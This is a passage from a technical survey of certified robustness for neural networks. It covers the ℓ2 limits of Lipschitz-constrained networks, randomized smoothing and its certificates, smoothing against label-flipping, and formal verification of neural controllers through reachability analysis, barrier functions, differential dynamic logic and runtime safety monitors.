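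The limit on the rate of change also lowers clean accuracy. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, while the best LipNeXt trained without generated images reaches 85.0%. Training for a larger radius lowers clean accuracy further. On ImageNet, it fell from 57.0% to 41.0% when the training radius was 1 instead of 36/255.

This trade-off does not seem inherent in the data. In the LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that images of different classes in many standard collections are far enough apart for a classifier to be both correct and robust on all of them. They also cite a theoretical result by Bubeck and Sellke that fitting the same data with a smooth function multiplies the number of parameters needed by the number of values in each input. That result is consistent with the gains from width, but size is not the only obstacle. When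 Hu and colleagues increased the number of ImageNet classes from 100 to 1,000, an ordinary network lost about 10 points of accuracy, while LiResNet lost about 30 points of both clean and certified accuracy. Some ImageNet photographs also have wrong labels or show several objects, so a single robust label may not make sense for them.

### Why the results concern ℓ2 distance

The radius formula has a version for ℓ∞ distance, with 2 in place of √2. A useful constant is hard to find, because orthogonal matrices preserve ℓ2 length but not ℓ∞ length. For example, a layer that turns the inputs a and b into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 has an ℓ∞ constant of √2, because raising both inputs by 1 raises the first output by √2. Applying the layer twice returns the original inputs, so the true constant for the pair is 1, but the product of the two layers' constants is 2. With n inputs, the constant of a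 single orthogonal layer can be as large as √n. Leino and colleagues found the product too loose for ℓ∞ and left that distance to other methods.

An ℓ2 certificate also covers a small ℓ∞ box, but at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 the box lets each value change by less than one brightness step. The ℓ∞ results in the section on certified training allow changes of 2 or 8 steps, so the certified accuracies there are not comparable with the ones here.

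### Why attention lacks a usable bound

Transformers, the networks behind most language models and many image classifiers, rely on attention. The input is a list of tokens, each representing a piece of text or a patch of a picture. Attention replaces each token with a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights depend on products of pairs of tokens, so the rate of change grows with the size of the tokens' values.

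A simplified case has three tokens with the values δ, s and −s, where δ is close to zero. Attention weights each value by the exponential of its product with the first token, so the first output is approximately

δ(1 + 2s²)/3.

If s is 1, the output changes as fast as δ does. If s is 10, it changes 67 times as fast as δ, and if s is 100, more than 6,600 times as fast, so no single constant bounds the rate of change for all inputs. Restricting the size of the tokens gives a finite constant, but in this example that constant grows with the square of the permitted size. Layer normalization, another standard part of transformers, divides by the spread of a token's values, so its rate of change rises without limit as the spread approaches zero.

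Researchers have designed forms of attention with a bounded rate of change. One uses the squared distance between tokens instead of their product, but its bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. In the LiResNet study, Hu and colleagues tested a transformer with another bounded form of attention on CIFAR-10 and certified 56.6% at a radius of 36/255. A version that mixed the tokens with fixed weights instead of attention reached 63.3%, and LiResNet reached 66.9%. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

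## Guarantees from random noise

Randomized smoothing provides certificates for networks of any design, including transformers, because its proof uses only the labels a network gives noisy inputs. The method adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each and takes a majority vote. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, no small change to the input can alter the outcome. The guarantee is statistical, and each answer takes many runs of the network.

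The idea came from differential privacy, in which analysts add noise to calculations on a database so that changing one person's record hardly affects the probability of any result. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the pixels of an image as the records. They used this method, PixelDP, to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet. Their bound was loose, so the classifier was always more robust than its certificates showed. Li and colleagues tightened the bound. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter at Carnegie Mellon then found the best possible bound in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

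### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be any classifier, which in this method is called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise η changes every input value independently, by an amount that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability of the most likely class and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

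R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The theorem also holds with a lower bound in place of pA and an upper bound in place of pB, which matters in practice because nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a neural network.

With two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(pA). To see why, suppose an attacker moves the input by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap. The argument assumes only that f assigns class A to a share pA of the old cloud. Cohen and colleagues asked which base classifier with this property would assign A to the smallest share of the new cloud.

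Such a classifier should use up its share pA on points that are common in the old cloud and rare in the new one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, the best way to do this is to rank all points by the ratio of the two probability densities and take them from the top until their share reaches pA. For two normal clouds of equal width, that ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst base classifier is therefore linear, with a flat border perpendicular to δ at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. It assigns A to a share

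Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the new cloud, which stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA).

The same linear classifier shows that the bound is tight. It matches everything known about f, and its smoothed version changes its answer as soon as δ is longer than R. A particular network may be robust beyond R, but proving that would require more than the class probabilities.

Two groups later connected this result to networks with a limited rate of change. They proved that if h(x) is the probability of a class under noise, then Φ⁻¹(h(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Smoothing therefore also limits a rate of change, without restricting the weights.

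### From theorem to algorithm

The certification algorithm has to estimate pA by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used these steps and settings:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on pA that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
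4. If the bound is above ½, return the candidate with a radius of σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

Even if all 100,000 copies agree, pA could be less than 1, because a class with probability p gets all n votes with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to 0.001 gives p = 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and a radius of 3.8σ. This is the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify, however robust the classifier is. A radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ about 24 million.

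Using fewer noisy copies also reduces the number of inputs that can be certified. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) estimates that certified accuracy falls on average by at most about z/√n, where n is the number of copies and z is roughly 3.1 for a 0.1% chance of error. The loss is about 1 percentage point with 100,000 copies, 3 with 10,000 and 10 with 1,000. This average is over all possible thresholds for pA, so the loss for a given model and radius may differ.

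### What a certificate covers

The guarantee applies to g, not to the base classifier f, which may still have adversarial examples very close to a certified input. To benefit from the certificate, users must therefore deploy g, which takes a vote over many runs of f, instead of f alone.

Each certificate also has a small chance of being false, a risk that sound verifiers do not have. At the usual setting, the algorithm returns a radius that is too large in at most one of every 1,000 runs on average. These errors come from unlucky noise, which an attacker cannot choose as long as the system draws fresh noise after receiving the input.

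A system can predict a class without computing a radius, which takes fewer noisy copies. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per prediction with 100 copies. The procedure abstained when the vote was too close, which happened on 12% of photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by moving an input to where the vote is nearly tied, so that the sampled vote often abstains even though the certificate still holds for the ideal classifier g.

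Certification took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on 2019 hardware. *RRISE* (2026) gives a total of more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor for all 50,000 validation photographs.

### Better base classifiers

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if that classifier recognises noisy images. Ordinary networks do this badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added noise. On 500 ImageNet photographs, they certified 49% at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%, and 12% at a radius of 3.0, with a clean accuracy of 44%. More noise extends the radius but hides more of the picture. A radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 brightness steps to one pixel, or 8 steps to each of 1,000 pixels.

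In 2020 Salman, Sun and colleagues, including Kolter, introduced denoised smoothing, which puts a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem applies because the two networks together form a base classifier. The method can therefore certify an existing classifier without retraining it, but certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was only 33%.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues from Google and Carnegie Mellon replaced the purpose-built denoiser with a diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, so they can already denoise. The group calculated which step corresponds to the noise level σ, rescaled the noisy image to match, ran the model once and passed the result to a classifier. They used publicly available networks for both and retrained neither. They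 certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 82.8%.

Running the diffusion model once worked better than its usual many-step process. One run produces a blurry but mostly faithful picture, while the full process adds sharp details that may belong to another class. Training on many noise levels also helped. On CIFAR-10 with σ at 0.5, clean accuracy was 72.3% with a standard diffusion model and 60.1% with a denoiser trained only on that noise level. Part of the improvement came from using a classifier trained on more images. At 0.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 63.0% with such a classifier and 55.7% with one trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

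Three papers from 2025 took different approaches:

- Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network, rRCM, to recognise a picture at any noise level, which removes the separate denoiser. Certifying a photograph with 100,000 copies took 1 minute 41 seconds. DensePure, a method that runs the diffusion model for several steps and votes on the results, took 52 minutes with 10,000 copies.
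- Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, kept the diffusion model but retrained the classifier on its worst mistakes. They searched for noise that the model removes badly enough to mislead the classifier, and used the resulting pictures for training.
- Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, chose the noise level separately for each input. The original proof does not allow this, because it compares two clouds of equal width. Their solution was a second smoothed classifier that picks σ and certifies that the choice stays the same nearby. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the chances of error add up. They also formalised their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

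The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, by ℓ2 radius. Most rows use the best noise level for each radius, so a row can combine results from several classifiers.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP (2019) | 16.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Smoothing with the tight bound (2019) | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| Denoised smoothing (2020) | 33.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | – | – |
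| Diffusion denoised smoothing (2022) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| rRCM (2025) | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | – |
| Diffusion denoising, retrained classifier (2025) | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |
| Dual smoothing (2025) | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 | – |

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figure at every radius, but they tested only 100 photographs. Their 74% at radius 0.5 therefore has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so it is not clearly better than the 71.1% from 2022. Their comparison with an earlier way of retraining the classifier is more informative, because they ran both methods themselves. The new method certified 74 photographs at radius 0.5, compared with 68 for the earlier one, and 56 at radius 1.5, compared with 49.

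The size of the classifier also complicates comparisons. When Lei and colleagues reran diffusion denoised smoothing with a smaller classifier, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 61.0%, ten points below the original result. Dual smoothing improved on an earlier method that also varies the noise, but in the same tests, an ordinary diffusion-denoised classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 did better at every radius up to 1.5. That classifier could not certify any inputs at radius 2.0, because using 10,000 noisy copies limits the radius to 3.2σ, or 1.6.

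### Comparison with deterministic certificates

At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, diffusion denoised smoothing certifies 54.3% of photographs, while LipNeXt, the best of the networks with a limited rate of change, certifies 22.4%. The smoothed classifier of 2019 also did better than LipNeXt, at 37%. A certificate for a large radius also covers every smaller one, so the classifier that certified 71.1% at 0.5 certifies at least 71.1% at 36/255 (0.14). LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at that radius.

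The advantage is smaller on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned a smoothed classifier that reached 65.5% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Its accuracy at the smaller radius of 108/255 (0.42) is therefore at least as high, compared with 55.8% for the best LipNeXt. At 36/255 (0.14), either method could be ahead, because LipNeXt has 81.7% and the smoothed classifier has at least 79.3%, its result at 0.25.

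Smoothing is more accurate in these comparisons, but they leave out how much computation it needs. LipNeXt runs once per photograph, and its certificates have no sampling error. Diffusion denoised smoothing needed 10,000 runs of two networks with a combined 857 million parameters. The smoothed classifiers had also learned from larger image collections.

### Making certificates cheaper

To avoid most of the runs, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network near the input, and reports certification almost ten times as fast. However, the theorem requires a valid lower bound on pA, which a linear approximation does not provide by itself.

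Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, accept a weaker guarantee. They replace the certificate with a test that needs little computation, such as whether the network's top score on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of typical, unlabelled inputs. The guarantee is that the test will approve an answer changed by an attack for at most 5% of future inputs, on average.

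On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 runs approved 70.1% of photographs. The shorter test approved 56.1%, using one run for the test and 50 to choose the label. An ordinary smoothing certificate applies to one particular input, and only bad luck with the noise can make it false. The shorter test's guarantee allows failures to concentrate in one class or kind of image, so it is better suited to a system that handles many ordinary inputs than to one in which a single failure would be a disaster.

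### Why ℓ∞ distance is difficult

Smoothing with normal noise certifies an ℓ2 ball. To cover an ℓ∞ box of half-width ε around an input with d values, the ball must reach the corners of the box, which are ε√d away. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. A radius of 1.0 therefore covers a box of half-width only 0.0026, or two thirds of a brightness step. Covering a half-width of 8/255 would take a radius of 12.2. Since 100,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 3.8σ, the noise would need a standard deviation of at least 3.2, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

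Other kinds of noise do not remove the problem. In 2020 three groups, led by Blum, Kumar and Yang, proved versions of the same limit. If the noise level stays fixed and the proof uses only class probabilities, the largest ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Keeping the same radius therefore requires the noise in each pixel to grow in proportion to √d. For the ℓp distances between ℓ2 and ℓ∞, where p is greater than 2, the radius scales as d^(1/p − 1/2).

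This matters less when the inputs can tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues pointed out that pictures with more pixels remain recognisable under stronger noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 picture gives a 56 × 56 picture with a quarter of the noise, and √d also falls by a factor of four. Higher resolution alone therefore need not shrink the box, although it does not enlarge it either.

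For small images and small changes, smoothing is still competitive. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ∞ box of 2/255 fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.44. The fine-tuned classifier that certified 65.5% at radius 0.5 therefore certifies at least 65.5% at an ℓ∞ distance of 2/255. AD-CERT, the best of the networks trained with interval bounds, certifies 65.1% at that distance, and its clean accuracy is 79.2%, compared with 91.2% for the smoothed classifier. At 8/255, the required radius is 1.74. The dual smoothing classifier of Sun and colleagues certified only 8.8% at 1.75, though they did not design it specifically for large radii. SortNet certifies 40.4% at 8/255.

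### Discrete changes and poisoned training data

The proof compares the noise around an original input with the noise around a changed one, and doesn't require the noise to be normally distributed. Different kinds of noise protect against different changes. To protect against an attacker who can change a few pixels by any amount, Levine and Feizi hid most of the picture and showed the base classifier only a small random selection of pixels. Suppose it sees 45 of the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, and the attacker changes five. The selection misses all five 74.4% of the time, so the attack can affect at most 25.6% of the votes. A class with more than 75.6% of the vote is therefore certain to keep its majority.

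*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists other versions of smoothing, including some for rotated or shifted pictures and some that defend against backdoors, which are hidden triggers an attacker plants during training. Researchers have also applied smoothing to the prompts of language models.

The noise can also go into the training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, considered an attacker who changes some training labels to make the model misclassify a chosen input. Their smoothed classifier is, in principle, a vote among many models, each trained on a copy of the data with some labels randomly flipped. The certificate for a test input is a number of training labels that an attacker could have changed without altering the prediction.

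With two classes, the Neyman–Pearson argument gives the share of the vote a class needs. If the noise flips each label with probability 0.3, a class needs more than 78.6% of the vote to be safe against one changed label and more than 90% against two.

Training thousands of models for every certificate would be impractical, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used linear classifiers, for which they could bound the outcome of the vote with a formula. This takes little more computation than ordinary classification, and the certificates are deterministic because the method involves no sampling. They cover only changes to the labels, not attacks that alter the training images or add new ones.

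## Proving that a neural controller keeps a physical system safe

A certificate for an image classifier covers one prediction. When a network steers a car or an aircraft, each output affects the next input, so a safety proof must cover every future state of the loop between the controller and the plant. The controller reads the current state and chooses an action, and the plant is the physical system it controls.

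The ACAS Xu specifications in the earlier sections limit the scores that a network gives in certain flight conditions, but they do not cover the loop between the network and the aircraft. Whether two aircraft stay apart also depends on how quickly an aircraft can turn, how often the network runs and what it advises a second later.

A braking car shows what a proof about the control loop needs. The car is p metres from a stationary obstacle and approaches it at v metres per second. Its controller picks an acceleration a and holds it until the next decision, at most T seconds later. Between decisions, dp/dt = −v and dv/dt = a. The strongest braking is a = −B, with B = 5 m/s². Safety means that p never falls below 0.

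### Following the loop for a few seconds

The reachable set at time t contains every state that the loop can be in at that time:

R(t) = {x(t) : x(0) is a permitted starting state}.

The loop is safe up to a time limit H if R(t) contains no unsafe state for any t from 0 to H. Suppose the car starts 50 to 52 metres away at 19 to 20 m/s and brakes fully. One second later its speed is between 14 and 15 m/s and its distance is between 32.5 and 35.5 metres, so the loop is safe up to that point.

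Tools can rarely compute this set exactly for a neural controller, so they enclose it in a larger one. At each control step, they bound the network's outputs over the current set, often with CROWN, and then enclose the system's motion until the next step. Each enclosure starts from the previous one, so errors accumulate.

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems, has a category for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) performed on 12 benchmarks. The table shows the tools' combined results. "Refuted" means a tool found a run that violates the specification.

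| Benchmark | State variables | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | proved |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 5 or 20 s | proved for all three controllers |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 10 s | proved |
| Aircraft climb and descent advisories | 3 | 10 s | proved or refuted, depending on the starting climb rate |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | proved |
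| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | one controller proved, one refuted |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | refuted |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | unsolved |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 6 s | proved for both controllers |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | proved only for a smaller starting set |

The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The benchmarks have from 2 to 12 state variables, but their difficulty depends only partly on that number. CORA proved the quadrotor benchmark in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach, from the developers of α,β-CROWN, divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. The docking benchmark has only four variables, but its speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, and both speed and distance are non-linear functions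 of those variables. CORA's simulations looked stable, but the enclosure it computed grew until it was useless. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so an enclosure has to remain useful through 500 decisions in 10 seconds. CORA succeeded on the cart only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width.

Training can make the proof much easier, as it does for image classifiers. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify a navigation controller with ordinary training, but 2.3 seconds for one trained on sets of inputs. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the returning tools solved essentially the same instances as they did then, some of them faster.

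### Guarantees without a time limit

A driver needs a guarantee that doesn't expire after 20 seconds. An invariant provides one. It is a set I of states that meets three conditions:

1. Every permitted starting state is in I.
2. Every state in I is safe.
3. If the loop is in I, it stays in I.

The condition p ≥ 0 is not an invariant for the car, because a car one metre from the obstacle at 20 m/s will crash however hard it brakes. The car needs enough room to stop:

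p ≥ v²/(2B).

At 50 metres and 20 m/s the stopping distance is 40 metres, so the condition holds. Under full braking the spare distance, p − v²/(2B), stays constant, and the car stops 10 metres short. Any other acceleration is acceptable if the car can still stop after keeping it up for T seconds:

p − vT − aT²/2 ≥ (v + aT)²/(2B).

A car that stops within the T seconds needs a slightly different formula. With T = 0.4, the car may coast for one period, because it will then be 42 metres away and need 40 metres to stop. It may not accelerate at 2 m/s², because it would then be 41.8 metres away and need 43.3.

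A barrier function expresses an invariant as a number h(x) that must not become negative. It is at least 0 in every starting state, below 0 in every unsafe state, and satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −γh

for some positive constant γ. The closer h is to 0, the more slowly it may fall. For the car, h = p − v²/(2B) works, and its rate of change is −v(1 + a/B). With h = 10, v = 20 and γ = 1, the condition requires a ≤ −2.5, so the car must already brake at half strength. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug delivery, describes how a barrier function can serve as an online safety filter, which solves a small optimisation problem at each time step to keep the system inside its safe set.

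A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target. It assigns each state x a number V(x) that is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and that decreases over time (dV/dt < 0) whenever the system is not at the target. If the target is a speed of zero, V = v² works, because full braking gives dV/dt = −2Bv, which is negative until the car stops. This proves that the car stops but not where, so it does not rule out a collision. The barrier function does, but it doesn't prove that the car ever stops.

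For complicated systems nobody may know a suitable formula, so researchers train a second network to serve as h or V. Training does not ensure that the conditions hold everywhere, so *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) calls verification essential. Ordinary robustness checks bound only a network's output, but these conditions also involve its derivative, which is undefined at a ReLU network's kinks. Changliu Liu's group at Carnegie Mellon has a method for verifying neural barrier functions by propagating symbolic bounds on derivatives, cited in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026). Shi, Li and colleagues applied certified training to controllers with Lyapunov functions in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024). A certificate can come from any source,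 as long as a sound method checks it. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes certificates, and a logic solver or the proof checker Lean checks them.

### From a control envelope to a network

André Platzer's approach starts from a proof about the physics instead of a trained certificate. His differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of the program α. A typical safety claim is

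start → [(control; plant)*] safe,

where the star stands for any number of repetitions. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, can prove such a claim from an invariant, and it can do so even when the equations of motion have no closed solution.

The "control" part is usually a control envelope, which lists permitted actions without choosing among them. The car's envelope permits full braking at any time and any other acceleration that passes the test above. A proof about the envelope covers every controller that stays within it, but a neural network is far too large to analyse in KeYmaera X. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, showed how to connect the two. Platzer was then at both Karlsruhe and Carnegie Mellon. Their method, VerSAILLE, has four steps:

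1. Prove the envelope safe in KeYmaera X, or take a proof from the literature, and keep its invariant.
2. Derive a monitor from the envelope with a tool called ModelPlex. The monitor is a formula about the state before a decision and the values the controller sets. If it is true, the envelope permits that decision.
3. Combine the two into a specification for the network: whenever the input satisfies the invariant, the output must satisfy the monitor.
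4. Give the specification to a neural network verifier, which searches for an input that satisfies the invariant and an output that violates the monitor.

For the car, the verifier must show that whenever p ≥ v²/(2B), the network either brakes fully or chooses an acceleration that passes the test. This check doesn't involve time or equations of motion. If no counterexample exists, the envelope permits every action the network takes inside the invariant. By induction, the loop therefore remains in the invariant after any number of decisions.

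The specification contains terms such as v², but most verifiers handle only linear constraints, so Teuber and colleagues built a second method, Mosaic. It bounds each nonlinear constraint with linear pieces and divides the inputs into non-overlapping regions, each with a linear query that an existing verifier can check. The approximation produces some false counterexamples. A ReLU network is exactly linear around any counterexample, so a solver can check the original nonlinear constraints there without handling the whole network. The result is a sound and complete verifier, N³V. Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries for one aircraft problem, where simply expanding the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion cases.

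*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) criticizes earlier safety proofs over unlimited time for combining their parts by hand. It proposes a language that connects network verifiers to theorem provers, so that a computer can also check how the parts are combined.

### Collisions that testing missed

In their first case study, Teuber and colleagues trained a cruise-control network with 256 ReLUs. N³V found unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these actions led to crashes in simulation. The researchers retrained the network twice, starting some of the runs in the unsafe regions. N³V then took 124 seconds to prove the retrained network safe for a trip of any length, except at very small gaps, where an emergency brake could take over. The researchers also tested four tools that compute reachable sets,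 using 0.009% of the same states. Only one tool proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds. The test was partly unrealistic, since the car can brake at about ten times the acceleration of gravity if the units are metres and seconds.

A network that steered a Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind did not crash in 30,000 simulated time steps, but N³V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the network's input space. These actions matter only in particular sequences of gusts, which the randomly generated wind almost never produced.

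The largest case study examined networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. These networks belong to ACAS X, the same family of systems as ACAS Xu. Each has 270 ReLUs, and the previous advisory determines which one runs. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Teuber and colleagues used an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved safe, and considered encounters with other aircraft in level flight.

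Of the eight cases, the two in which the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend" were safe. In the other six, N³V found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe advice per network. In one example, the network advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then a descent at that rate. A near collision follows six seconds later. The envelope contains safe advice for these situations, so the collisions were avoidable.

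The two positive results leave out the advisory "clear of conflict", and a partial search found counterexamples even in these two cases when the other aircraft was climbing or descending. N³V is also limited to much smaller networks than the best tools for local robustness, which can handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs. Those tools examine a tiny neighbourhood of one input, while N³V has to cover every state in the invariant.

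### Monitors that override the network

A network that fails verification can still be part of a safe system. The monitor from step 2 is a short formula, so a computer can evaluate it before every action and replace any action that violates it. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) compared two ways of doing this for a car following another on a motorway. VeriPhy replaces a forbidden action with a fallback such as braking. Justified Speculative Control, a form of shielding, chooses the permitted action the network rates highest.

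The researchers trained a network in a public driving simulator, then tested it by making the car in front brake hard. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without protection and in none with either kind of protection. It had failed to learn to brake in time partly because cars in the simulator rarely make emergency stops.

Prebet and colleagues then trained a second network with frequent emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 random test runs, but the verifier found 11,059 regions of unsafe behaviour where none of those runs had started. Simulations started from these regions produced thousands of crashes.

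A monitor works only if the system starts inside the invariant, because no action can prevent a crash once a car is too close to stop. It also needs a fallback action that is always available and safe. Braking works for a car following another, but some systems have no obvious equivalent. For those systems, verifying the network beforehand is more useful.

Tianhao Wei and Changliu Liu at Carnegie Mellon proposed running the verifier itself while the system operates. Liu's group also develops ModelVerification.jl, an open-source toolbox of verification methods. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, considered networks that meet unforeseen inputs or continue to learn after deployment. A proof made in advance would have to cover every input and every future version of the weights. Their method proves only what the system needs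 now. At each time step t it checks that the current network maps the current input set into the permitted output set:

f_t(X_t) ⊆ Y_t.

Verifiers are normally too slow for this, but successive problems are very similar. Wei and Liu kept the case splits from the previous step, skipped the calculation when a change was within a margin they had already proved, and otherwise recalculated only the layers that had changed. This made verification up to 100 times faster. The check covers one output at a time, so it protects the whole loop only if the permitted set comes from an invariant or something similar. If the check fails, the system has to stop until someone repairs the network.

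### When the model of the physics is wrong

A proof about the control loop applies to a model of the physical system. The car's invariant assumes that it can brake at 5 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s is 67 metres instead of 40, so a car 50 metres from an obstacle will crash even though it satisfies the invariant. Prebet and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the braking strength and the reaction time a range instead of a single value, though somebody still has to choose the range correctly.

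They also found that the simulator did not match its own written specification. Under the specification, the action "brake" always slows the car, but in the simulator's default setting it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would therefore "brake" by speeding up to 15. The proof does not cover such a car, so they trained their networks with direct control of the brakes. Even then, some simulated cars crashed during an emergency stop that had been proved safe. These crashes occurred because the simulator calculated motion in coarse time steps, and they disappeared when the steps were finer. The proof was right in this case, but Prebet and colleagues acknowledge that the model will sometimes be wrong instead.

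Small modelling choices can reverse a result. In ARCH-COMP, three tools proved that the single pendulum was safe and immrax disproved it, although all four used the same network. The three tools modelled a controller that updates its output every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies. Immrax can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and with such a controller the pendulum reaches the safe range too late.

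### Cameras

The controllers discussed so far take a few numbers as input, such as distance and speed. A vision-based controller instead takes thousands of pixels from a camera, and no formula specifies which images a given position can produce. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) identifies this lack as an obstacle even to finding failures.

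Corina Păsăreanu, who works at Carnegie Mellon and NASA Ames, led a study of an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle at which it is pointing. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the network and the camera with a table of probabilities estimated from 11,108 labelled images, rather than trying to verify the network itself. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, for instance, the network was correct 67.5% of the time, reported a left turn 30.4% of the time and reported a right turn 2.1% of the time.

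They combined the table with a simple model of the aircraft with five positions and three headings, and used a standard program to calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave the safe range. For example, if the aircraft is centred and straight but the network estimates that it is pointing left, the controller turns it right. If the network makes the same mistake again, the controller turns it further right, past the angle limit. Multiplying the published probabilities gives about a 1% chance that the aircraft exceeds this limit within the first two control steps.

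The group also added a run-time guard, a set of conditions on the network's internal values that tend to hold when its estimate is wrong. About 82% of the images passed this check. When an image fails, the system takes another, and after ten failures in a row it aborts. With the guard, the 1% in the example falls to about 0.4%.

These figures estimate risk but do not prove that the system is safe. They are valid only if future images come from the same distribution as the 11,108, with the same mix of light and weather. The guard's model also treats repeated images as independent, so it gives ten failures in a row a probability near zero, although fog or a dirty lens would affect all ten. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images. More images would narrow these intervals but would not account for a change in conditions. Within a two-hour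 limit, they could calculate the intervals only for a time horizon of four in their model, compared with 30 for the simple estimates.

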